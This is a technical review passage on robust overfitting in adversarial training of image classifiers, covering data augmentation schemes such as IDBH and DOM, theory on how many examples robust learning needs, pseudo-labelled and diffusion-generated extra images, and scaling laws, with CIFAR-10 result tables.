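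*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) supports the case for diversity in a different setting, a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. With a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, only one of RandAugment's operations, a change of contrast, improved robustness alone. Solarize and two others clearly reduced it, yet including them in the full mixture still helped. This conflicts with the gain Rebuffi and colleagues got from dropping Solarize, Invert and Posterize together. Their single-operation results suggest that Invert accounted for most of that gain. If so, a moderately harmful operation may still help by adding variety.

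### IDBH

From these experiments, Li and Spratling designed a scheme called Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH). Each image passes through four layers, and each layer acts with its own probability:

- a horizontal flip
- Cropshift, their new cropping method
- one change of colour or shape, such as brightness, contrast, shearing or rotation
- Random Erasing, which removes a random region much as Cutout does

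Cropshift removes a fixed total number of rows and columns, divided at random among the four sides, and places what remains at a random position in the frame. It chooses the crop and the position independently, whereas in pad-and-crop the crop determines the position, so Cropshift produces more variety at the same hardness. Li and Spratling used a grid search to find the probabilities and strengths of all the augmentation layers that together gave the highest robustness. They made a milder version because the strong one did less well with weight averaging.

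The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Augmentation | Best | Final | Best, averaged weights | Final, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.2 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Cutout | 49.2 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 48.8 |
| CutMix | 49.7 | 48.1 | 50.6 | 47.5 |
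| AutoAugment | 49.2 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| IDBH, weak | 50.3 | 48.9 | 51.7 | 49.9 |
| IDBH, strong | 50.7 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 50.8 |

Li and Spratling emphasise that strong IDBH ends training at 50.0%, above the 48.2% that pad-and-crop reaches with early stopping. With early stopping in both cases, the gain is 2.5 points. By the same comparison, Cutout and CutMix gain 1.0 and 1.5 points without weight averaging, so they also helped here. Rice and colleagues had found no gain from Cutout at the best checkpoint, but they measured it with PGD and preferred a smaller patch.

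The CutMix results also limit how widely the conclusions of Rebuffi and colleagues apply. With CutMix on this small network, averaging improved the best checkpoint by 0.8 points but worsened the final one by 0.6, so CutMix did not keep the snapshots stable enough for the average to keep improving. The five-point gain from averaging appeared with a much larger network trained with TRADES.

Most of the gain from IDBH does not depend on Cropshift, since the best checkpoint still reached 50.2% when a retuned pad-and-crop replaced it. IDBH also helped on a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width 10, although Li and Spratling did not retune the scheme for that network. Strong IDBH raised the best checkpoint from 53.4% to 55.8% and the final one from 48.2% to 54.0%. Weak IDBH with weight averaging reached 57.7%, close to the 58.1% that Rebuffi and colleagues reported for CutMix on a network of the same depth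 and width. Averaging again did little to prevent overfitting, since accuracy fell to 54.1% by the final checkpoint.

On SVHN, IDBH raised a pre-activation ResNet-18 from 47.5% to 54.6% at its best checkpoint and from 40.9% to 54.1% at its final one. Augmentation can therefore help a great deal on house numbers, and CutMix's small gain there is probably because it doesn't suit them. On TinyImageNet, with the CIFAR-10 settings, the best checkpoint improved by only 1.1 points under Auto-PGD.

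*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) gives similar figures for IDBH, with robust accuracy of 50.7% at the best checkpoint and 50.0% at the final one. IDBH combined with the paper's own training recipe reached 51.5% at both checkpoints, and weight averaging raised both to 52.3%.

### Matching the augmentation to the network

The right augmentation hardness depends heavily on the size of the network. Li and Spratling trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet with a width factor of only 1. AutoAugment, which had gained about a point on the ResNet-18, lowered this network's best checkpoint from 45.1% to 42.6%. Cutout worked best with 8-pixel squares on the narrow network and 20-pixel squares on the ResNet-18. Retuned IDBH improved the narrow network by only one point. An augmentation that fails on one network may be too hard for it, and the same settings might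 work on a larger one.

Later methods try to reduce the tuning. *AROID* (2023) trains a second network to choose the augmentation for each image during adversarial training, and rewards it for choices that are varied and suitably hard. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on one simply augmented copy of each image and several heavily augmented ones. The heavily augmented copies add variety, while the simple copy ensures that the network still trains on images that resemble the test set. This method also uses weight averaging.

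### Augmenting only the images a network has memorised

If a limited set of memorised images causes robust overfitting, augmenting the rest may be unnecessary. In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) observed that when overfitting begins, the network suddenly becomes confident about the original and attacked versions of many training images at the same time. When they ranked the images by their loss on each version, the most confident tenths overlapped by about 90%, so the loss on the original images is enough to identify the memorised ones.

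Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM) begins at the first cut in the learning rate. If an image's clean loss is below a threshold, DOM augments the image, checks the loss again, and tries again if it is still too low. The attack then perturbs the result as usual. A variant removes the low-loss images from the batch instead.

For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class. Most images that the network classifies correctly would fall below the threshold. In practice, the method is closer to augmenting everything late in training than to selecting a few memorised images.

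Lin and colleagues tested it on a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack and averaged it over three runs.

| Augmentation on CIFAR-10 | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.0 | 42.7 |
| RandAugment on every image | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| RandAugment with DOM | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| Removal of low-loss images | 42.9 | 32.9 |

DOM improves the final checkpoint by 2.4 points over ordinary RandAugment but leaves the best one unchanged, so it doesn't help someone who stops early. On CIFAR-100, the best checkpoint with DOM and RandAugment was 1.1 points below the best with pad-and-crop. On SVHN it was 0.6 points below, although the final checkpoint was 6.1 points above.

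Removing the images made the network far less robust under AutoAttack, even though the best checkpoint's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.3% to 55.5%. Li and Spratling found that PGD also overstated the benefit of AutoAugment, though to a lesser extent. An earlier paper had reported a large gain under PGD, but under AutoAttack the final checkpoint trained with AutoAugment was only half a point above early-stopped pad-and-crop.

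## Extra and synthetic images

The last of the four remedies adds new training images instead of varying existing ones as augmentation does. The new images are either photographs from another collection or synthetic images sampled from a generative model. On CIFAR-10, about half a million extra images can close the overfitting gap and also raise the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by several percentage points. None of the other remedies has done both to the same extent.

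### Why robustness may need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples that robust and ordinary learning need for a very simple kind of data. Each example belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and has $d$ features:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector $\theta^\star$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The noise σ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to estimate $\theta^\star$ from $n$ labelled examples.

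A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner uses $\hat w = yx$ as its estimate and classifies a new example by the sign of $\langle \hat w, x\rangle$. The estimate is poor for every individual feature, but the errors mostly cancel when the score sums thousands of features. With high probability, the classifier misclassifies at most 1% of new examples.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε pushes every feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Errors in the estimate do not cancel in that sum.

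Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and σ = 5. If the classifier's weights are estimated from one example, new examples score 10,000 on average in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the absolute weights add up to about 40,700, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by 10,200, and the classifier gets roughly half of the new examples wrong. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the absolute weights add up to only 11,700. The attack then lowers the score by 2,900, leaving an average of 7,100, which is ten standard deviations above zero.

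In general, when noise dominates the estimate, the absolute weights average about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the attack lowers the score by about $0.8\,\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping this below $d$ requires $n$ to exceed about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of this order is enough for a robust accuracy of 99%, and that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer. The number of examples that robust learning needs satisfies

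$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for two constants $c$ and $c'$, over a range of perturbation limits up to 1/4. If the number of features grows sixteenfold, ordinary learning still needs one example, while robust learning needs about four times as many as before.

The lower limit holds because, with few examples, even the best estimate of $\theta^\star$ is close to zero in every feature. If every entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. The two classes are then indistinguishable given only the training data, and no classifier does better than guessing.

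### What the theorem leaves open for deep networks

The theorem does not imply that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs 55 times as much data, even though each image has 3,072 values and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified. Real pixels are also far from independent, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in photographs may be much smaller than in their model. The lower limit applies to algorithms that must work for most possible values of $\theta^\star$. An algorithm with some prior knowledge of the right answer could need less data, and convolutional layers build in some knowledge about images.

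The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data. The same paper describes a second model, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of the two values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, consists mostly of nearly black or nearly white pixels, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images networks needed to become robust on it. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference.

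The theorem also doesn't model the course of training. It explains why robust accuracy might stay low with too little data, but not why it rises and then falls. The regression model of Donhauser and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to explaining the fall, because in that model, fitting too few examples exactly gives a less robust result than fitting them more loosely.

Experiments on real images agree with the theorem, at least in direction. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. A network adversarially trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set classified 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

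*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) identifies settings in which a larger training set lowers a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed data.

### Learning robustness from unlabelled images

Labelled photographs are expensive to collect, but much of what robustness requires may not depend on labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected robust error into two parts. The first is the ordinary classification error, which requires labels to measure. The second is instability, or how often a permitted perturbation can change the prediction, regardless of the correct class. The TRADES loss has a similar structure, with a cross-entropy term that uses the label and a Kullback–Leibler term that does not.

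Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the extra examples in the Gaussian model need no labels. The learner builds a rough classifier from a few labelled examples and uses it to guess the labels of the rest. It then averages those examples, using the guesses, called pseudo-labels, in place of true labels.

Suppose a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The correct ones contribute $+\theta^\star$ to the average and the wrong ones $-\theta^\star$, so the signal in the average is a third of its full length but still points in the right direction. The length does not affect a linear classifier's predictions, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. The learner therefore needs only a constant factor more examples than it would with true labels.

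Irrelevant examples do more harm. If half the unlabelled examples carry no information about the class, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones and therefore four times as many examples in total.

### Half a million photographs with pseudo-labels

Carmon and colleagues applied the same idea to CIFAR-10. They took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most images in the collection fall outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a network with an eleventh class for everything else. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that this network scored highest, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image.

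The rest of the method, robust self-training, takes three steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images in the ordinary way, without attacks, because the pseudo-labels only have to be accurate on unperturbed images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the extra images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, here with TRADES.

The final network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 10, reached 62.5% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 under a PGD attack tuned against it. The published TRADES network scored 55.4% under the same type of attack. When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same extra images without adversarial training, robust accuracy was 0%, so the images help only if the network also trains on perturbed versions of them.

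With 100,000 extra images, the gain was about half as large, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make the trend hard to judge. Robustness also improved noticeably when only half of the extra images were relevant. With pseudo-labels from a network trained on only 8,000 labelled images, the final network still beat fully supervised training on all 50,000.

SVHN comes with 531,000 additional labelled images, so pseudo-labels can be compared directly with true ones. Under PGD at 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the main training set of 73,000 images, 86.0% with the additional images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the additional images and their true labels. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the additional images rather than their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding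 unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement gained by adding the same number of labelled images.

### Large swings on a smaller network

Rice and colleagues used the same 500,000 images to train a pre-activation ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Each batch was half CIFAR-10 images and half extra images. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% without extra data. This was the only remedy in their study that clearly improved on early stopping.

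However, robust accuracy averaged only 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The 6.9-point difference is probably not a typical overfitting gap, because the smoothed learning curve stayed fairly flat while individual epochs varied over a range of almost ten points.

These swings are much larger than the half-point standard error of the CIFAR-10 test set, so they reflect real changes in the network between epochs. Choosing a good epoch therefore gives a more robust network, and 1,000 held-out images are enough to identify that epoch. Early stopping remained essential here even though there was little overfitting to avoid.

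Rice and colleagues did not explain the swings. They did not average the weights, and doing so might well have smoothed out the swings. Weight averaging helped Rebuffi and colleagues when they trained with 500,000 extra images.

### From generator to training batch

Suitable extra photographs do not exist for every task, and finding them takes work even when they don't need labels. Most research since 2021 has therefore used synthetic images. The procedure resembles robust self-training, but the extra images come from a generative model instead of an external collection. The details below come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

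The trainer first needs a generator that has learned only from the original training set. The usual choice is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. To create an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The model in this paper, EDM, takes about 20 steps per image.

The next step is to sample far more images than the training set contains. In the paper, sampling five million images for CIFAR-10, or 500,000 per class, took about 11 hours on four A100 graphics processors. Adversarial training of the 28-layer Wide ResNet for 400 epochs takes about 23 hours on the same hardware at the paper's largest batch size. Sampling therefore adds a good deal of computing time, though later training runs can reuse the images.

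Each image then needs a label. A class-conditional generator takes the class as an input, so that class is the label. Images from an unconditional generator get pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier, which in the paper has a clean accuracy of 96.15% on CIFAR-10. With a million images, training on class-conditional images gave 63.35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and training on unconditional images gave 62.45%. The conditional images were also slightly more realistic, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

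Some generated images are poor or ambiguous. To filter them out, the trainer scores every image by the ordinary classifier's confidence and keeps the top 20% of each class, which leaves one million of the five million. The paper skips this step for larger training sets, and training on five million unfiltered images worked slightly better than training on one million filtered ones. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to distinguish real from synthetic images under attack. Selecting images by this network's score worked better than selecting them at random.

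Finally, every training batch mixes original and generated images in a fixed ratio. At a ratio of 0.3, a batch of 512 contains about 154 original images and 358 generated ones. An epoch still consists of 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so it takes as long as an epoch without generated images. Any gain therefore comes from the variety of the images rather than from more training.

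A ratio of 0.3 gave the highest robust accuracy of those the paper tested with a million generated images. Generated images alone did better than the original images alone, but a mixture did better than either. With five million images, a ratio of 0.2 beat 0.3 by 0.05 to 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

### How a generator can add information

It may seem odd that a generator trained on 50,000 images can teach a classifier anything that those images could not. Sehwag and colleagues analysed the trade-off. They measured robustness as the average distance from an example to its nearest adversarial example, and bounded a classifier's robustness on real images from below:

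$$\text{real robustness} \;\ge\; \text{training robustness} - \text{generalisation penalty} - \text{shift penalty}$$

The generalisation penalty is the difference in robustness between the sampled training images and new images from the same generator. More samples can reduce it, and the generator can produce an unlimited number. The shift penalty is the difference in robustness between generated and real images, and adding samples does not remove it.

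Sehwag and colleagues proved that the shift penalty is at most the average distance the generated images of each class would have to move to match the distribution of the real ones. This holds because if a generated image is at least a distance $r$ from any adversarial example, a real image of the same class at a distance $t$ from it is at least $r - t$ from any such example. The distance between the distributions is very hard to estimate from samples, so the theorem explains the trade-off but offers no practical guarantee.

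So a generator helps if the benefit of a smaller generalisation penalty outweighs the harm from the difference between its images and real ones. It cannot supply facts about cars that are missing from the training set. But its design and training build in assumptions about how images vary, which are the kind of prior knowledge that could get around the lower limit of Schmidt and colleagues.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, found that adding even unrealistic images, drawn at random from a normal distribution, could improve robustness. A plausible reason is that a network can learn to keep its predictions stable around an input that shows no recognisable object, which would fit the division of robust error into accuracy and stability.

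### The first results with synthetic images

Gowal and colleagues reported 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.49% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, which beat the previous best results without external data by 9.0 and 3.3 points. These results were also higher than most earlier ones that used external photographs.

The images account for only part of the nine-point gain. The 66.1% reported in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* came from a 70-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 16 that trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million generated images, whereas the earlier network had trained for 200 epochs. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 60.1% with the same architecture using CutMix and weight averaging, without any new images, so the gain over their result is six points. The gain is about the same for the 28-layer network of width factor 10, which scored 63.4% with generated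 images and 57.5% with CutMix.

Sehwag and colleagues reported gains on CIFAR-10 of up to 7.5 points under ℓ∞ perturbations and 6.7 under ℓ2, relative to baselines without synthetic data. They found diffusion models more useful than generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Their 34-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10 reached 60.6% under AutoAttack, 2.5 points more than the CutMix network of the same depth and width.

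These comparisons combine results from papers that differ in training length, batch size and loss. They leave little doubt that synthetic images help, but they do not show how many are needed or how they affect the overfitting gap.

### How many images close the gap

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) answers both questions with runs that differ mainly in the number of generated images. Each run trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, using TRADES with a ten-step attack at 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The second column gives the average number of times each generated image appeared during training, calculated from the length of the run and the ratio of 0.3.

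| Generated images | Uses per generated image | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
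| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19 | 64.28 | −0.09 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

Synthetic images reduce robust overfitting and also improve the best checkpoint. With 500,000 of them, the final checkpoint gains 17.5 points. Early stopping alone would have recovered 9.1 of those points, and the other 8.4 are an improvement in the best checkpoint. The improvement is still 5.3 points over the 57.5% that the same architecture reached with CutMix and weight averaging.

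Nearly all of this comes from the first half-million images. Using 50 million adds only another 1.8 points to the best checkpoint. The paper attributes the plateau to the network's limited capacity, but the length of the run must also contribute. In 400 epochs the network trains on only 14 million generated images in total, so it never uses most of a pool of 50 million. The gains beyond one million images may also be small partly because only the smaller sets were filtered.

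The second column suggests that the network overfits because it sees the same generated images too many times. The gap is large when it sees them more than a hundred times and nearly disappears below about seventy. As the number of generated images grows, training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises, which also suggests that the network has less opportunity to memorise.

How often the original images recur seems to matter less. Another run from the same paper used 20 million generated images and lasted 2,400 epochs, with original images making up a fifth of each batch (a ratio of 0.2). Each original image appeared about 480 times, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images, which overfitted badly. Yet the final checkpoint was within 0.01 points of the best one, apparently because the constant supply of unfamiliar images kept the network from fitting the original ones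 too closely.

If repetition is the main cause of overfitting, longer training should require more images to prevent it. In a run of 2,000 epochs, a set of 500,000 images would repeat 140 times, as often as the set of 100,000 did in the table. The paper did not test this prediction, so the threshold of half a million images is established only for this network and schedule.

### Early stopping with enough images

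With at least 500,000 generated images, the best checkpoint comes within the last few epochs, and choosing it instead of the final one changes robust accuracy by at most 0.15 points. Five runs with a million images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so such differences are probably noise, and early stopping no longer gives a noticeable gain.

With 50,000 or 100,000 generated images, by contrast, early stopping still adds five to seven points. The paper continues to use early stopping by default because checking a validation set takes little compute and a trainer cannot know in advance whether there are enough images.

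With enough generated images, longer training raises robust accuracy, just as it usually raises clean accuracy in ordinary training. Without them, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs at a batch size of 2,048 lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

### Label smoothing and weight averaging in the baseline

The run without generated images may also have used two of the other remedies. The paper lists weight averaging, with a decay rate of 0.995, among its general training settings and says it used label smoothing of 0.1 throughout, with no exception mentioned for this run. If the run used both, they did not prevent its nine-point fall, even in combination with TRADES.

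Given the earlier experiments, this is expected for weight averaging, because the average covers only about the last two epochs and the best checkpoint came about 300 epochs before the end.

The evidence about label smoothing is less certain. The paper also reports that the training loss approaches zero in the last epochs when there are no generated images. With ten classes, a loss measured against labels with 0.1 smoothing cannot fall below 0.50. The paper may be referring to a loss measured against one-hot labels, but possibly this run did not use smoothing. Even then, smoothing of 0.1 is unlikely to have closed a gap of this size, because uniform smoothing produced only modest gains in other studies.

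### Other datasets and borrowed knowledge

Synthetic images help less on some other datasets. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports results for the 28-layer Wide ResNet at 8/255, trained with and without a million generated images. On SVHN, the generated images raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.8% to 61.9%, although the network that used them also trained for twice as many epochs. On TinyImageNet, where the number of epochs was the same, robust accuracy rose only from 21.6% to 23.4%.

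The generator in that experiment was trained only on TinyImageNet. Replacing it with one trained on the full ImageNet raised robust accuracy to 31.3%. The second generator was trained on many more photographs of the same kinds of objects, so part of the gain comes from external data, even though the generated images are synthetic. A fair comparison between methods therefore has to consider the generator's training data as well as whether the classifier was trained on external photographs.

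## What limits the gain from synthetic images

On CIFAR-10, half a million synthetic images eliminate robust overfitting. Increasing the number to 50 million adds less than two points of robust accuracy for a 28-layer network trained for 400 epochs. More realistic images, longer training and larger networks have brought further gains, but all three require more compute. A 2024 scaling study predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute.

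### Image quality and FID

The usual measure of how realistic generated images are is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts every real and generated image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of those features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower values are better.

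A diffusion model produces poor images if it takes too few denoising steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* varied image quality by changing the number of steps, and trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10 on a million generated images at each quality level. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

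| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 61.92 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 62.24 |

Training with the best synthetic images gave robust accuracy 5.6 points higher than training with the worst, and nearly all of the improvement came between five and ten steps. Even the worst images raised the network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%. The 57.8% may be slightly too high, because the network scored only 57.3% under 40-step PGD, which is normally the weaker attack.

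In the class-conditional results, each halving of FID goes with a gain of about 1.2 to 1.3 points, both from 35.5 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 1.8. If that rate held, halving FID again would add little more than a point. FID is also a doubtful target near zero, because the paper computes it against the training images, and a generator that copied them would score close to zero and add nothing.

FID also doesn't measure whether images match their labels. The class-conditional images made with ten steps have a worse FID than the best unconditional ones (2.48 versus 1.96), yet they gave slightly higher robust accuracy (62.81% versus 62.45%). Realism therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of class-conditional generation, and more accurate labels could plausibly explain the rest.

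### Measuring distance under attack

Sehwag and colleagues proved a bound on the shift penalty that takes labels into account. It depends on the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images within each class, which is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to match the real ones.

Since this distance is hard to estimate from samples, Sehwag and colleagues proposed a substitute called ARC. They train a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both by up to ε. Without an attack, even a four-layer network separates the two almost perfectly for every generator they tried, so accuracy on unperturbed images can't be used to rank the generators. As ε grows, the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the two distributions are close. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50%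 line.

If all real images are at one point and all generated images are at another, a distance $c$ away, the attacker can make them identical once ε reaches $c/2$. The best discriminator's accuracy is 100% below that ε and 50% above it, so ARC is 0.5 × $c/2$, or $c/4$. In general, the class-by-class distance is at least four times ARC. A large ARC therefore proves that a generator is far from the real data, but the two can be far apart even when ARC is small.

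Sehwag and colleagues used ARC to investigate why diffusion models work better than generative adversarial networks. They found that ARC correctly predicted which generators transferred more robustness to real images, while FID did not. The table above, which seems to contradict their finding on FID, comes from an experiment that varied the number of steps in a single type of generator. FID may be adequate for tuning one generator but unreliable for choosing between different kinds.

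### Classes that are easier to tell apart

The generated images that most closely resemble real ones may not be the most useful for training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) argue that how easily a learner can distinguish the generated classes also matters. They were partly motivated by computing time, since an older diffusion model had taken more than 99 GPU-days to sample 100 million images.

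They use the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which the two real classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The synthetic classes have means $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$ with the same noise, so at $c = 2$ they are twice as far apart as the real ones. The number of synthetic examples that their theorem requires for a given robust accuracy is proportional to $1/c$, so doubling the separation halves that number. The learner has to find the direction of $\mu$, and a wider separation makes that direction easier to distinguish from the noise. It also makes the pseudo-labels more accurate.

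In simulations, wider separation between classes improved robust accuracy less when synthetic examples were plentiful. With few examples, raising $c$ from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy from 65.6% to 76.0%. With more examples, the same change increased it from 82.4% to 83.4%.

At $c$ = 1.5, the synthetic data are further from the real data than at $c$ = 1. This makes the bound of Sehwag and colleagues worse, yet the classifier trained on these data gets better. The bound limits the harm a mismatch can do but doesn't measure how much a learner can gain from the data.

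To apply the idea to images, Ouyang and colleagues added a contrastive term to each denoising step to push apart the features of different images in a batch. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using images from two diffusion samplers. The contrastive guidance changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. With a million images, it raised accuracy from 59.03% to 59.74% for one sampler and from 59.85% to 59.99% for the other. For both samplers, 200,000 guided images gave lower accuracy than a million unguided ones, so guidance saved far fewer images than the theory might suggest.

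One possible reason is that diffusion models already produce images that are easy to classify. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, cite earlier evidence that networks classify diffusion-generated images more easily than real ones. They suggest that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic data help, but leave the question to future work.

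### Training length and network size

With enough synthetic images, training can continue for much longer, but the gains eventually shrink. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* trained the 28-layer Wide ResNet on 20 million generated images. The final checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.8% after 400 epochs, 65.6% after 800, 67.1% after 1,600 and 67.3% after 2,400. The first two doublings added 1.8 and 1.5 points, but the last 800 epochs added only 0.2. At the speed reported for the 400-epoch run, 2,400 epochs would take nearly six days on four A100 GPUs.

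Repeated images probably did not cause the plateau. After 1,600 epochs, the network had trained on each of the 20 million images about three times. Another run of the same length used 50 million images, each about 1.3 times, and reached practically the same accuracy, 67.2%.

Network size is a more likely limit. A 70-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 16 reached 65.5% with a million images and 400 epochs, 2.2 points above the smaller network. With 50 million images, it reached 70.7% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 67.2% for the smaller network after 1,600. The larger network's lead grew to 3.5 points, though the longer run may account for some of the increase. On CIFAR-100, its lead grew from 3.0 to 3.8 points, and its final accuracy was 42.7%.

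### Better generators and outside data

A generator trained on outside photographs can overcome the limits of a small dataset. On TinyImageNet, images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet gave 31.3% robust accuracy, almost eight points more than images from one trained only on TinyImageNet, though the outside photographs may not account for the entire difference. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per class, compared with 500 in TinyImageNet, and 800 more classes.

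But training the generator on outside data was not enough on its own. Gowal and colleagues had also used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, but it was older, and their network reached only 26.7% despite training for twice as many epochs. The network trained with images from the newer generator, which used the same outside dataset, scored 4.6 points higher. The TinyImageNet experiments also used different proportions of original images in each batch, so we can't tell precisely how much of the gain came from more photographs and how much from a better generator. They do suggest that restricting a generator to a small dataset sacrifices a lot of possible robustness.

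### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more compute could raise robust accuracy. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from generators with FIDs between 35.5 and 1.65, and the networks saw almost every image only once. In one of their formulas, the test loss is

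$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither affects the third, which only better images can reduce. At an FID of 1.76 that floor is 0.56, and with perfect images it would still be 0.48. A more flexible formula puts the two floors at 0.55 and 0.52, so the benefit of perfect images is uncertain and may be small.

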